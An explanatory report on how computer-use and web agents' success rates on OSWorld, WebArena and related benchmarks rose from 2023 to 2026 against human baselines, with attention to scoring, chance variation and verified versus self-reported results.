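# Computer-use agents' reported success rates since 2023 and the gap to humans

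## What a computer-use success rate measures

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a task by observing a screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes or code. A user types an instruction in ordinary language, such as to tidy a spreadsheet or change a browser setting, and the agent operates the software, usually through the same windows and menus a person would use. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check for each. They usually summarize the results as a success rate, which is the share of tasks where the agent achieves the required result.

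OSWorld is the desktop benchmark that developers cite most. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, April 2024) introduced it with 369 tasks. The best agent tested in that paper scored 12.24%, and the human testers scored 72.36%. By 7 August 2026, a single model had reached 86.0%, and an agent with more elaborate software around its model had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results table. Understanding these percentages requires knowing what an agent does within a task and how a program decides whether it succeeded.

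### One task, from instruction to score

Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the benchmark, illustrates the benchmark with the instruction "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." Before the agent starts, a configuration file sets up a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset after every attempt. The machine runs Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and for this task it already has a presentation open in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart to PowerPoint. Xie and colleagues start many tasks partway through like this because people often want help with work they have already begun.

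The agent receives the instruction and an observation of the machine, which in the simplest setup is a screenshot. Testers can also supply the accessibility tree, a structured text listing of the elements on the screen, or a screenshot with numbered marks over the buttons and fields. The agent replies with an action, written as a line of Python code that moves the mouse or presses keys. Each round of observing and acting is one step. For the slides, a sensible first action would be to click the second-last thumbnail in the side panel. The machine carries out the click and returns a new screenshot, in which that thumbnail should be highlighted. The agent might next click the last thumbnail while holding Shift, then open the menu that contains the duplicate command.

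To click, an agent has to convert a description such as "the second-last thumbnail" into screen coordinates, a step called grounding. Some agents use the same model for planning and grounding, while others use a separate model for grounding. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, timed each stage of Agent S2, an open-source agent in which a large model plans each step and a smaller one supplies the coordinates. After the action, the large model compares the new screenshot with the plan to check that the action had its intended effect. The software that connects these model calls, including its prompts, tools, memory and control flow, is called the scaffold.

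The loop stops when the agent issues DONE, issues FAIL to declare the task impossible, or uses up its step budget, the maximum number of turns it may take. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first screenshot to the stop. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps, which they considered enough for most tasks, but testers can choose a different budget. The sample command in the OSWorld documentation also sets it to 15, with a three-second pause after each action, while every leaderboard entry above the human figure has a budget of 100.

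An evaluation script, which Xie and colleagues wrote by hand, then inspects the state the agent left the machine in. For an office document, the script typically brings the right window to the front, saves the file, copies it out of the virtual machine and compares it with a reference file containing the correct result. Other tasks need other checks, and the benchmark has 134 evaluation functions in all. If the instruction is to remove Amazon's cookies, the script reads the browser's cookie store. If the instruction is to address an email to everyone who still owes tuition, the script checks the recipient field for their addresses.

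The score depends only on the final state. An agent that opens four wrong menus before finding the duplicate command scores the same as one that goes straight to it, and an unexpected route to the right file also gets full marks. Each task normally scores 1 or 0, but some evaluators return a fraction for a partly correct result, so the success rate is strictly the average task score. No whole number of successes out of 369 comes to 12.24%, so even the first published record presumably included fractional scores.

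The score does not measure time either. Abhyankar and colleagues report that an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a job they expect a typical user to finish in under 30 seconds. They also recalculated the scores of 16 agents, weighting each success by the ratio of necessary steps to steps taken. The score of Agent S2 with Google's Gemini 2.5 fell from 41.4% to 28.2%.

### The task set

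Of the 369 tasks, 268 involve a single application and 101 require several. The software is mostly free and open-source: LibreOffice, the image editor GIMP, the VLC media player, the Thunderbird mail program, Chrome, the code editor VS Code and the operating system's own tools. Xie and colleagues collected the tasks from forums, tutorials, how-to sites and earlier benchmarks, which supplied 84 of them. Thirty tasks are deliberately impossible, usually because they require a feature the application lacks. The agent scores on those only by issuing FAIL.

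Many published OSWorld scores cover only 361 of the benchmark's 369 tasks. The other eight need a Google Drive account, and their setup often fails because of network address changes or missing credentials. XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, which runs the benchmark, lets testers either configure the eight by hand or leave them out, according to its *OSWorld* project page. The choice changes a score only slightly. An agent that scores 72.6% on 361 tasks would score between 71.0% and 73.2% on the full set, depending on how many of the eight it passed.

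Most OSWorld tasks are short. Abhyankar and colleagues counted the fewest actions each one requires. Two graduate students mapped the published solutions onto OSWorld's list of actions, checked each other's work and performed every sequence in the virtual machine to confirm that it passed the evaluator. They allowed keyboard shortcuts but mostly excluded scripts, so the counts reflect how many actions an efficient person would need with a mouse and keyboard. The average ranged from 4.6 actions for GIMP to 13.6 for the spreadsheet program. Epoch AI reports a median of six from the same data. A typical six-action task is to fill the background layer of an image with green. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions and 5% need more than 50. Marking a set of multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet takes 104.

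A high success rate on OSWorld means that an agent can do small, realistic chores, each typically part of a larger job. It also reflects how well the agent interprets unclear instructions. Epoch AI's reviewers found many instructions close to ambiguous, and they were surprised how often guessing the intended meaning seemed the hardest part. For example, one task requires the agent to align text boxes on three slides, and the two reviewers disagreed over whether that clearly meant the text inside the boxes or the boxes themselves. An agent that uses Impress perfectly can fail such a task by making a reasonable but wrong guess. Separately, Epoch AI judged that roughly one task in ten contains a serious error.

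### Where the human figure comes from

The human baseline of 72.36% comes from the original study. Xie and colleagues gave every task to computer science students who had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or used the software before. They recorded whether each student completed the task correctly and how long it took. The median time was 111.94 seconds, though a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. Epoch AI suspects that students spent much of the extra time on these tasks learning unfamiliar programs such as GIMP.

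People completed 267 of the 369 tasks, or 72.36%. Their success rate varied little between task groups, from 70.5% on the group that contains the browser, mail and media programs to 75.0% on operating-system tasks. The best agent in the same study, GPT-4 working from the accessibility tree, varied far more, scoring 26.5% on VS Code and GIMP tasks but 3.0% on tasks that span several applications.

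The study does not break down why people failed the other 102 tasks. Epoch AI assumes the causes were a mix of ambiguous instructions, flagging motivation and tasks that were broken at the time. The 72.36% success rate comes from technically minded students using the software for the first time, so it is a poor estimate of the best a person could do. A regular LibreOffice user would very likely beat it. The figure also comes from the 2024 version of the tasks. XLANG Lab corrected the benchmark in July 2025 and re-ran the agents, but still compared them with the figure of about 72% from its original study. An agent that beats the human figure today has therefore done so on a somewhat different test from the one the students took.

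### How the leaderboard sorts results

The July 2025 correction produced OSWorld-Verified, the name of both the repaired task set and a new leaderboard. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the team wanted a leaderboard because published scores had become increasingly hard to compare. Developers had been running the benchmark on their own machines, and some had modified tasks to get higher scores.

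A developer who wants a verified result can arrange for XLANG Lab, which created the benchmark, to run the agent's code. The developer must let the lab publish the agent's implementation but can keep access to the underlying model private. Alternatively, an institution that XLANG Lab trusts can run the test and share its monitoring data and trajectories (step-by-step records of what the agent did) so that the lab can check them. Results that a developer publishes without using either route are self-reported.

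A model's self-reported and verified scores can differ considerably. According to Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark scores, Anthropic reported 78.5% for its model Claude Sonnet 4.6, using its own revised testing software. The verified score for the same model, with the same 100-step limit, is 72.1%. The testing software, the model's settings or chance may explain most of that gap, but the two scores alone are not enough to determine how much each contributed. Self-reported testing can be at least as careful as verified testing, however. Steel.dev lists Anthropic's scores for two other models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5, as averages over five runs, more than nearly any verified entry has.

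XLANG Lab divides the entries into three classes. A general model has broad abilities, such as conversation and programming, and can also operate a computer when prompted. A specialized model has been trained specifically for computer use. An agentic framework is an elaborate scaffold that organises one or more models into a workflow, often with one model for planning and another for grounding.

The "Coding action" column marks agents that can run a script or terminal command instead of using the graphical interface, which matters because some OSWorld tasks need only a terminal. The "Multi-rollout" column marks agents that attempt each task several times and submit one attempt. These columns are separate from the agent's class. For example, Coasty CUA v1 is listed as a general model with coding actions, and UiPath's Screen Agent as an agentic framework without them. The five rows below come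 from Yutori's copy of the table, and all have a budget of 100 steps.

| Entry | Class | Coding action | Multi-rollout | Success rate | Runs | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Agentic framework | Yes | No | 90.2% | 1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | General model | No | No | 86.0% | 1 | 0.0 |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | Specialized model | No | No | 80.4% | 2 | 2.2 |
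| Agent S3 with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, best of 10 | Agentic framework | Yes | Yes | 72.6% | 1 | 0.0 |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5, single attempt | Agentic framework | Yes | No | 62.6% | 10 | 1.5 |

A run in this table is one pass over the whole task set. The best-of-10 entry counts as a single run, even though it used ten rollouts of every task, five with each model.

### How much of a score is chance

*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of 72.6% and presents it as surpassing human performance, which is 72.36%. The lead of 0.24 percentage points is smaller than the 0.28 points that one task out of 361 is worth.

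Suppose that the tasks are a random sample from a much larger stock of similar tasks, and that an agent either passes or fails each. The standard error of the success rate, its typical distance from the rate over the whole stock, is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the success rate as a fraction and $n$ the number of tasks. With $p = 0.726$ and $n = 361$ this comes to about 2.3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, about 4.6 points, so it runs from roughly 68% to 77%. The error shrinks near the top of the scale: for the 90.2% entry the interval is about plus or minus 3 points.

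The human figure also has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, an agent needs about 79% before its lead over the students is clearly more than sampling noise. Eight of the fifteen verified entries above 72.36% reach that threshold. It is probably too strict, because the agents and the students attempted nearly the same tasks, and a task-by-task comparison could detect a smaller difference. The standard error formula is also only a rough guide, because Xie and colleagues picked tasks for popularity, helpfulness and diversity rather than at random.

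Run-to-run variation is how much an agent's score changes when it attempts the same tasks again. The score changes because language models usually choose their output with some randomness and because pop-ups and page-loading delays occur at different moments. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues note that the same agent often succeeds at a task on one attempt and fails badly on another. Over ten runs of Agent S3 with GPT-5, the success rate had a mean of 62.6% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. That much variation would arise if the agent had a 50% chance of success on about a third of the tasks and always succeeded or always failed on each of the others.

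Repeating the test reduces this variation but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. For Agent S3 with GPT-5, the formula gives a standard error of 2.5 points for a single run. Run-to-run variation accounts for about a third of the variance and the choice of tasks for the rest, so averaging ten runs lowers the standard error only to about 2.1 points. The average is a much better estimate than a single run of the agent's success rate on these 361 tasks, but only a slightly better estimate of its success rate on similar tasks.

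Most developers have run their agents fewer times than that. Of the fifteen verified entries above the human figure, fourteen rest on one run and one, Holo3-35B-A3B, rests on two. The table lists the standard deviation of the fourteen as "0.0" because they have no second run to compare. If single runs at the top of the table vary about as much as Agent S3's, two entries have to differ by around 4 points before one can rule out chance. Claude Fable 5, at 86.0%, leads Claude Opus 5 by 2.6 points, which is below that threshold.

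## Desktop and phone scores from 2024 to 2026

The best OSWorld score rose from 12.24% in April 2024 to 90.2% in July 2026, but the scores over that period do not all come from the same version of the test. The early scores are for the original tasks, and nearly all the important ones after July 2025 are for the corrected tasks. Some scores are also self-reported, while others are verified.

The table below separates these cases. The verified rows come from Yutori's copy of the official leaderboard and use the dates listed there. The self-reported rows come from the developers' own announcements up to January 2025 and after that from Steel.dev's list of published scores. The last column is the share of the original gap that each agent closed. In April 2024 the students led the best agent by 72.36 − 12.24 = 60.12 points, so for an agent with a success rate of $s$ percent the share is

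$$\frac{s - 12.24}{60.12}$$

A share above 100% means the agent beat the human figure. The two scores that define the gap come from the original tasks, so the shares are approximate from July 2025 onwards.

| Date | Agent | Tasks | Result | Type | Success rate | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2024 | GPT-4 with accessibility tree | Original | Benchmark authors | Single model | 12.24% | 0% |
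| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), 15 steps | Original | Self-reported | Single model | 14.9% | 4% |
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), 50 steps | Original | Self-reported | Single model | 22.0% | 16% |
| Jan 2025 | Computer-Using Agent | Original | Self-reported | Single model | 38.1% | 43% |
| Jul 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Corrected | Verified | Single model | 43.9% | 53% |
| Aug 2025 | CoACT-1 | Corrected | Verified | Framework | 60.8% | 81% |
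| Oct 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Corrected | Verified | Single model | 62.9% | 84% |
| Dec 2025 | Agent S3, best of 10 | Corrected | Verified | Framework | 72.6% | 100% |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Corrected | Self-reported | Single model | 72.7% | 101% |
| Feb 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Opus 4.5 | Corrected | Verified | Framework | 74.5% | 104% |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Corrected | Self-reported | Single model | 75.0% | 104% |
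| Apr 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Corrected | Verified | Single model | 73.1% | 101% |
| Apr 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | Corrected | Verified | Single model | 80.4% | 113% |
| May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Opus 4.7 | Corrected | Verified | Framework | 83.6% | 119% |
| Jul 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Corrected | Verified | Framework | 90.2% | 130% |
| Aug 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | Verified | Single model | 86.0% | 123% |
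| Aug 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Corrected | Self-reported | Single model | 86.1% | 123% |

### The first computer-use releases

In October 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its first model with a computer-use feature. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* reports a score of 14.9% on OSWorld with the standard 15 steps. That is only 2.7 points above GPT-4's score from April, which falls within the new score's 95% interval of 11.3% to 18.5%.

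GPT-4 had the accessibility tree, however, while Claude had only screenshots. The next-best screenshot-only system scored 7.8%, according to Anthropic's announcement, so Claude nearly doubled the record in that category. Every verified entry that now scores above 50% also works without the accessibility tree.

Anthropic also tested the model with 50 steps and a prompt it had optimized for the test, and the score rose to 22.0%. The model was still far behind people, especially on tasks that span several applications. It completed 40.8% of the tasks in VS Code and GIMP, compared with the students' 73.5%, and 10.9% of the tasks that span several applications, compared with their 73.3%. GPT-4 had also been weak on such tasks six months earlier.

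OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) announced the next record on 23 January 2025. The model, which powered OpenAI's web agent Operator, combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. It scored 38.1%, against 22.0% for the previous best. This 16-point gain in three months was the largest on the original tasks, and it meant that agents had closed 43% of the gap to humans.

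When XLANG Lab tested OpenAI's model on the corrected tasks in July 2025, the model scored lower than that 38.1%, with 31.3% at 50 steps and 30.5% at 100. By the higher score, OpenAI had closed 32% of the gap to humans.

The step budget may explain the difference. Steel.dev notes that OpenAI's launch score used a different budget, and that Agent S2's developers give the January model 32.6% at 50 steps. But the extra 50 steps did not help in XLANG Lab's test, so the budget is probably not the whole explanation. XLANG Lab also tested "computer-use-preview", a version OpenAI offered to developers that may not be identical to the January model.

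The prompts may have differed too. In an example that OpenAI published, the instruction comes with tips, including the machine's password, advice to copy and paste text instead of retyping it, and permission to declare the task infeasible. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include a score without the tips.

### Frameworks lead, and single models catch up

XLANG Lab's July 2025 re-runs were the first to test many agents on the same tasks, and frameworks scored well above single models. The best single model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 43.9%. The GTA1 framework scored 53.1% with OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as its planner, while o3 alone scored 23.0% with the same 100 steps. Agent S2.5, also with o3, reached 56.0% on 31 July, and CoACT-1 reached 60.8% on 4 August. CoACT-1 had 150 steps for that score but did almost as well with 100, scoring 59.9%.

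XLANG Lab said CoACT-1 had reached 84.4% of human capability, which is the agent's score divided by the human score of about 72%. This is higher than the 81% in the table because it includes the starting point: GPT-4 was already at 17% on the same scale in April 2024. XLANG Lab concluded that OSWorld was "far from saturated" and that agents still had substantial room to improve before they matched people. The first verified score above the human figure came four months later.

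The frameworks' lead over single models on the verified board shrank from 17 points in August to half a point at the end of October 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9%, 19 points above Claude Sonnet 4, while the best framework that made one attempt per task, GTA1 with GPT-5, scored 63.4%. The remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

Agent S3, making ten attempts per task, stayed ahead. It scored 69.9% in October 2025 with GPT-5 and 72.6% in December after its developer, Simular, added attempts by Claude Opus 4.5.

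Frameworks then moved ahead again. In late February 2026, the best verified framework led the best verified single model by 11 points, 74.5% to 63.3%. By 20 April a single model was ahead by 2 points, and in August a framework led by 4. Some of these shifts reflect who submitted results and when. For example, the February lead shrinks to under 2 points if we include the 72.7% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.6 earlier that month.

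### When agents crossed the human figure

When agents passed 72.36% depends on the kind of agent. The table below uses only verified results. It also gives the first score above about 79%, the level at which a lead over the students is clearly more than chance.

| Kind of agent | First verified score above 72.36% | First verified score above 79% |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N system | Agent S3 with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5: 72.6%, 11 December 2025 | None by August 2026 |
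| Framework, one attempt per task | HIPPO Agent with Opus 4.5: 74.5%, 25 February 2026 | Pointer Agent with Opus 4.7: 83.6%, 21 May 2026 |
| Single model | Holo3-35B-A3B: 80.4%, and Kimi K2.6: 73.1%, both 20 April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B: 80.4%, 20 April 2026 |

Before that, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% on 8 March 2026, about one task short of the human figure. Two models passed that figure on 20 April. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so by less than a point, so Holo3's result is much stronger evidence that a model has passed it. H Company trained Holo3 specifically for computer use. Judging by its name, the model is fairly small, with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. However, its two runs differed enough that even its lead over the 79% level is uncertain.

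General models took longer to reach 79%. Coasty CUA v1 scored 82.8% on 1 July with the help of coding actions, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 80.7% on 9 July using only the graphical interface.

Using self-reported scores would make the single-model date more than ten weeks earlier. Steel.dev dates Anthropic's 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5 February 2026 and OpenAI's 75.0% for GPT-5.4 to 5 March. A 6 February correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 specifies that its OSWorld results are for OSWorld-Verified. On these dates, a single model crossed the threshold 20 days before the first single-attempt framework, which reverses the order in the table.

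Neither model is on the verified board. OpenAI's newest single models there date from July 2025, and Google's Gemini appears only inside other developers' frameworks. The verified date of 20 April 2026 is therefore best read as the latest date by which single models had passed the human score. They may well have passed it in February, but a lead of 0.3 points is too small to be sure.

On 23 October 2025, a firm that Steel.dev lists as TheAGI Company reported a score of 76.26% for its system OSAgent. If the score is right, OSAgent beat the human figure seven weeks before Agent S3 did, and by a wider margin. The August 2026 board has no entry for OSAgent, and the company did not name the model it started from. It trained OSAgent by reinforcement learning on OSWorld's own virtual machines, which could raise the score without making the agent equally good elsewhere, so the result is weaker evidence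 than a verified one.

### Where developers' scores and re-runs differ

For most models with both kinds of score, the developer's figure is close to the verified one. Moonshot AI reported 63.3% for Kimi K2.5, and the verified score is the same. Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged over four runs with the official testing software, and the verified run scored 1.5 points higher. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported a five-run average of 85.0%, and the verified run scored 86.0%. We would expect differences of about this size from chance.

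The two large exceptions are OpenAI's January 2025 model, which scored 6.8 points below its launch figure, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has a gap of 6.4 points. The dates help explain the Sonnet gap. The verified run is from March 2026, while Anthropic's 78.5% is from a re-test it published on 30 June, after fixing a tool for zooming in on the screen and changing the limit on how much the model may write per turn.

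Anthropic first reported 79.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and later 85.4% with the revised software. This 5.8-point gain suggests that the revision could account for most of the other model's 6.4-point difference, though Anthropic may also have changed other settings between the two Mythos tests.

The revised testing software also accounts for part of the difference between Anthropic's earlier and later scores. Steel.dev warns that the 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, reported in May 2026 with the new software, is not directly comparable with older entries. That score is nearly 11 points above the 72.7% reported for Opus 4.6 less than four months earlier, but perhaps half of the gain could come from the software.

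### The record since April 2026

Between 20 April and 1 August 2026, eight single models from seven developers posted verified scores above the human figure. The highest were Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 at 83.4%. Among frameworks, Pointer Agent reached 83.6% in May, and an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed reached 90.2% on 25 July, higher than any of the single models. All seven framework entries above the human figure can run code as well as click, but only one of the eight single models, Coasty's, can do so.

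Progress near the top of the scale is easier to see in failure rates. The best verified framework's failure rate fell from 39.2% in August 2025 to 9.8% a year later, and the best verified single model's fell from 56.1% to 14.0%. Both are about a quarter of what they were. A score of 90.2% is equivalent to failing about 35 of the 361 tasks, which leaves little room for improvement. Epoch AI estimated that one task in ten contains a serious error, and if that still holds for the corrected set, there is almost no room left.

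Sources disagree about who holds the record. Steel.dev's list does not include Intelligence Indeed's agent and puts Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max first, with a self-reported 86.1% from 3 August, equal to the verified score for Claude Fable 5. The newest OSWorld-Verified results on the list are from 22 September, when Xiaomi reported 82.0% for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and 80.8% for the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash. Both have open weights, so anyone can now download and run a model that scores above the human figure without relying on its developer's service.

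Several leading developers have stopped reporting OSWorld-Verified scores for their newest models. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, omit the test and instead give 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor with much longer tasks. That figure is a partial score, which gives credit for each requirement met, so it is not comparable with Agent S3's 72.6% from December 2025. Steel.dev lists partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 of 69.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 70.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, but no score for Claude Opus 5.5 on either version of OSWorld. For most of the strongest models, the comparison with the 72.36% human figure therefore ends in August 2026.

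*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and used language models to judge whether agents fulfilled each one. Claude Opus 5, one of the top models, scored 75.7% by this method, against 83.4% on OSWorld. The paper also found that models made click errors and took actions unrelated to the current subgoal. These mistakes do not lower an OSWorld score, so a model can score 83.4% and still make many of them.

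### Windows and Android

OSWorld's scored tasks all run on Ubuntu. Xie and colleagues also wrote 43 Windows tasks, but only for analysis, so the Windows scores come from *Windows Agent Arena* (September 2024). Bonatti and colleagues at Microsoft adapted OSWorld's framework to build this benchmark, which has 154 tasks. Their agent, Navi, completed 19.5% of them, and a person working without help completed 74.5%. They also cut the running time from more than ten hours to 20 minutes by using many cloud machines at once, an approach XLANG Lab later copied for OSWorld-Verified.

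In May 2024, Rawles and colleagues at Google published *AndroidWorld*, a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 phone apps. Like OSWorld, it checks the state of the device after the agent has finished. Their best agent completed 30.6% of the tasks, and people completed 80.0%.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran Agent S3 on all three benchmarks in October 2025, so results across the benchmarks can be compared using the same scaffold. The scores below are for a single attempt per task.

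| Benchmark | First best agent | People | Agent S3, October 2025 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (Ubuntu) | 12.24% | 72.36% | 62.6% | 84% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 19.5% | 74.5% | 50.2% | 56% |
| AndroidWorld | 30.6% | 80.0% | 68.1% | 76% |

Scores rose sharply on all three benchmarks, but least on Windows. With three attempts per task and a judge to choose among them, Agent S3 reached 56.6% on Windows, still 18 points below the person. ByteDance's technical report of September 2025 shows a similar pattern for UI-TARS-2, a model the company trained for computer use. It reports 50.6% on Windows Agent Arena, which closes 57% of the gap to the human score, 47.5% on OSWorld (59% of the gap), and 73.3% on AndroidWorld (86%). The model's verified OSWorld score from October is higher, at 53.1%.

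Agents may lag on Windows partly because developers focused on OSWorld, the test they cited most and tuned their agents for. Agent S3's developers, for example, were competing for its top position. If this focus explains the lag, some of the progress on OSWorld is specific to its applications and tasks. The Windows tasks could also be harder for agents relative to people, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

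Phone agents passed the human baseline at about the same time as desktop agents, or slightly before. In October 2025, H Company reported that Surfer 2, a framework that operates browsers, desktops and phones, scored 87.1% on AndroidWorld, 7 points above the human baseline. In the same report, Surfer 2 scored 60.1% on the desktop benchmark OSWorld, 12 points below the human baseline. The first verified OSWorld entry to beat that baseline came two months later.

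## Web scores from 2023 to 2026

In October 2025 tests, H Company's Surfer 2, the framework that had beaten the human baseline on phones, scored 69.6% on WebArena and 97.1% on WebVoyager (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, *Surfer 2*, 2025). WebArena runs copies of websites on the tester's own machines and checks most results with scripts, while WebVoyager sends agents to live websites and relies on people or a language model to judge the outcome.

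### WebArena and VisualWebArena

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built four working websites for *WebArena*: an online shop, a discussion forum, a GitLab site for managing code, and the back office of an online store. They filled the sites with data from real counterparts and added a map, a copy of the English Wikipedia and some user manuals. Nothing depends on the live internet, so testers can reset the sites and start every agent from the same point.

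The benchmark's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, so many are variations of the same task. In one template, the agent must create an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, and changing the site names produces new tasks. In some tasks, the agent answers a question, such as when the user last bought shampoo. In others, it must find a particular page or change something on a site.

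If the task is to answer a question, the evaluator compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. Depending on the task, it requires an exact match, looks for key words, or uses GPT-4 to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. If the task is to change something on the site, a program inspects the site. For example, when the agent has to ask a forum whether one needs a car in New York, the program checks that the newest post is in the right forum and contains the right words.

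Zhou and colleagues gave the models the accessibility tree of each page rather than a screenshot. GPT-4 scored highest at 14.41%, while GPT-3.5 scored 8.75% and Google's text-bison-001 scored 5.05%. When the researchers told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, its score fell to 11.70%, because it wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. The published rates imply that, with this instruction, GPT-4 succeeded on 12 more of the 36 impossible tasks but 34 fewer of the other 776.

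The human baseline on WebArena is 78.24%. Five computer science graduate students attempted one task from each of 170 templates and took 110 seconds on average. Zhou and colleagues found that half of the students' failures came from misreading the request or leaving the job incomplete, for example by giving a travel distance instead of a travel time, so people often failed tasks they could have done. *WebATLAS*, a 2025 paper on web agents, instead takes the 78% as a sign that many WebArena tasks are impossible.

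*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to tasks that require looking at pictures. Its 910 tasks use WebArena's shop and forum plus a new classified-ads site with 65,955 listings, and about a quarter include an image in the instruction. In one task, the agent has to add "something like what the man is wearing" to a wish list. A vision model then checks whether the item on the list is a polo shirt and whether it is green.

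The weakest model on this benchmark, CogVLM, scored 0.33%, or three tasks out of 910. GPT-4 scored 7.25% from page text alone and 12.75% when the researchers added automatic image captions. GPT-4V, which accepts images as input, scored 15.05%. Adding numbered marks over the clickable elements raised its score to 16.37%, the best result in the paper.

Koh and colleagues tested seven college students on 230 VisualWebArena tasks, one from each template, and the students completed 88.7% of them. Several students had helped write the benchmark, so they probably knew the sites better than a newcomer would, although none attempted a task they had created. Some failures came from impatience. When asked to find one exact image among thousands of posts, students often gave up after 5 to 10 minutes. Koh and colleagues expect strong agents to do better than people at this kind of search.

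### WebArena scores since 2023

The table below shows how the leading WebArena score rose. Most of the later scores are from two pages on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results: *Web Task Automation on WebArena All tasks* and *Autonomous Web Navigation on WebArena 812 tasks*. The last column is calculated as in the OSWorld table, with a starting gap of 78.24 − 14.41 = 63.83 points.

| Date | System | Help with the sites | Success rate | Gap closed |
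|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2023 | GPT-4 | General prompt | 14.41% | 0% |
| 2024 | SteP | Site-specific hints | 33.5% | 30% |
| Aug 2024 | Jace.AI | Not listed | 57.1% | 67% |
| Jan 2025 | OpenAI Operator | Site-specific hints | 58.1% | 68% |
| Feb 2025 | IBM CUGA | Site-specific hints | 61.7% | 74% |
| Sep 2025 | DeepSky Agent | Not listed | 66.9% | 82% |
| Oct 2025 | Surfer 2 | Prompt for each category | 69.6% | 86% |
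| Jan 2026 | ColorBrowserAgent | Not listed | 71.2% | 89% |
| By May 2026 | OpAgent | Site-specific hints | 71.6% | 90% |
| May 2026 | cotomi Act | Answer-format hints only | 75.7% | 96% |

On WebArena, agents had closed two thirds of the gap to humans by August 2024, when the best OSWorld scores were still far below the human figure. Progress on WebArena then slowed. Its record rose by about 18 points between January 2025 and May 2026, while the OSWorld record more than doubled.

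The evaluator may be part of the reason. *ActionEngine* (2026) notes that it can reject a correct answer because of its formatting or because the question has several valid answers, so even an agent that understands the sites perfectly would fail those tasks. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes a corrected edition, WebArena-Verified, with audited tasks and reference answers, but the scores in the table are for the older tasks.

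The developers also used somewhat different test setups. Andreux and colleagues had to repair the map site by hand before running Surfer 2, and they took a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges where the benchmark uses a language model to assess answers. A difference of a point or two between neighbouring rows is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than the other.

### Site-specific gains and general ones

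WebArena has only a handful of sites, and developers can study them before the test. SteP takes advantage of this most directly, giving its agent a library of written instructions to call on for common jobs on those sites. Its score of 33.5% is 19 points above the first GPT-4 result. Both systems used GPT-4 models, so most of the gain probably came from the instructions and the software that chose between them. Much of the library would have to be rewritten for a different shop or forum.

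OpenAI also gave Operator separate prompts for each site. Andreux and colleagues loosely followed this approach, giving Surfer 2 short introductory prompts for each category. Surfer 2 still completed only 58% of the shopping tasks, compared with 77% of the forum tasks.

Other developers had the agent do the preparation. *ActionEngine* crawls each site in advance and maps its pages and the actions that connect them. It then practises on one generated task per WebArena template and corrects the map whenever an attempt exposes a mistake. The practice tasks differ from the test tasks in their details but come from the same templates. This is sensible preparation for a company's own software, which the agent will use thousands of times, but the resulting score is a poor guide to how the agent would do on a site it has never seen.

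Three other ideas from 2024 depend less on particular sites:

- Tree-search agents try several actions, have a model rate the pages that result, and return to the most promising one.
- Agent Workflow Memory turns successful attempts into reusable routines and adds them to the prompt for later tasks.
- AgentOccam strips clutter from the page text and removes rarely useful actions, so the model has less to read and fewer choices to make.

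Simpler page text should help on almost any site. Learned routines carry over to the extent that sites resemble each other, and an agent can learn new ones without a person writing them. Tree search is harder to use outside a test because some actions, such as placing an order or posting publicly, can't be undone, and no tester resets a live site's database. *WebATLAS* (2025) describes an agent that avoids some of these problems by simulating actions and also uses a memory of past experience.

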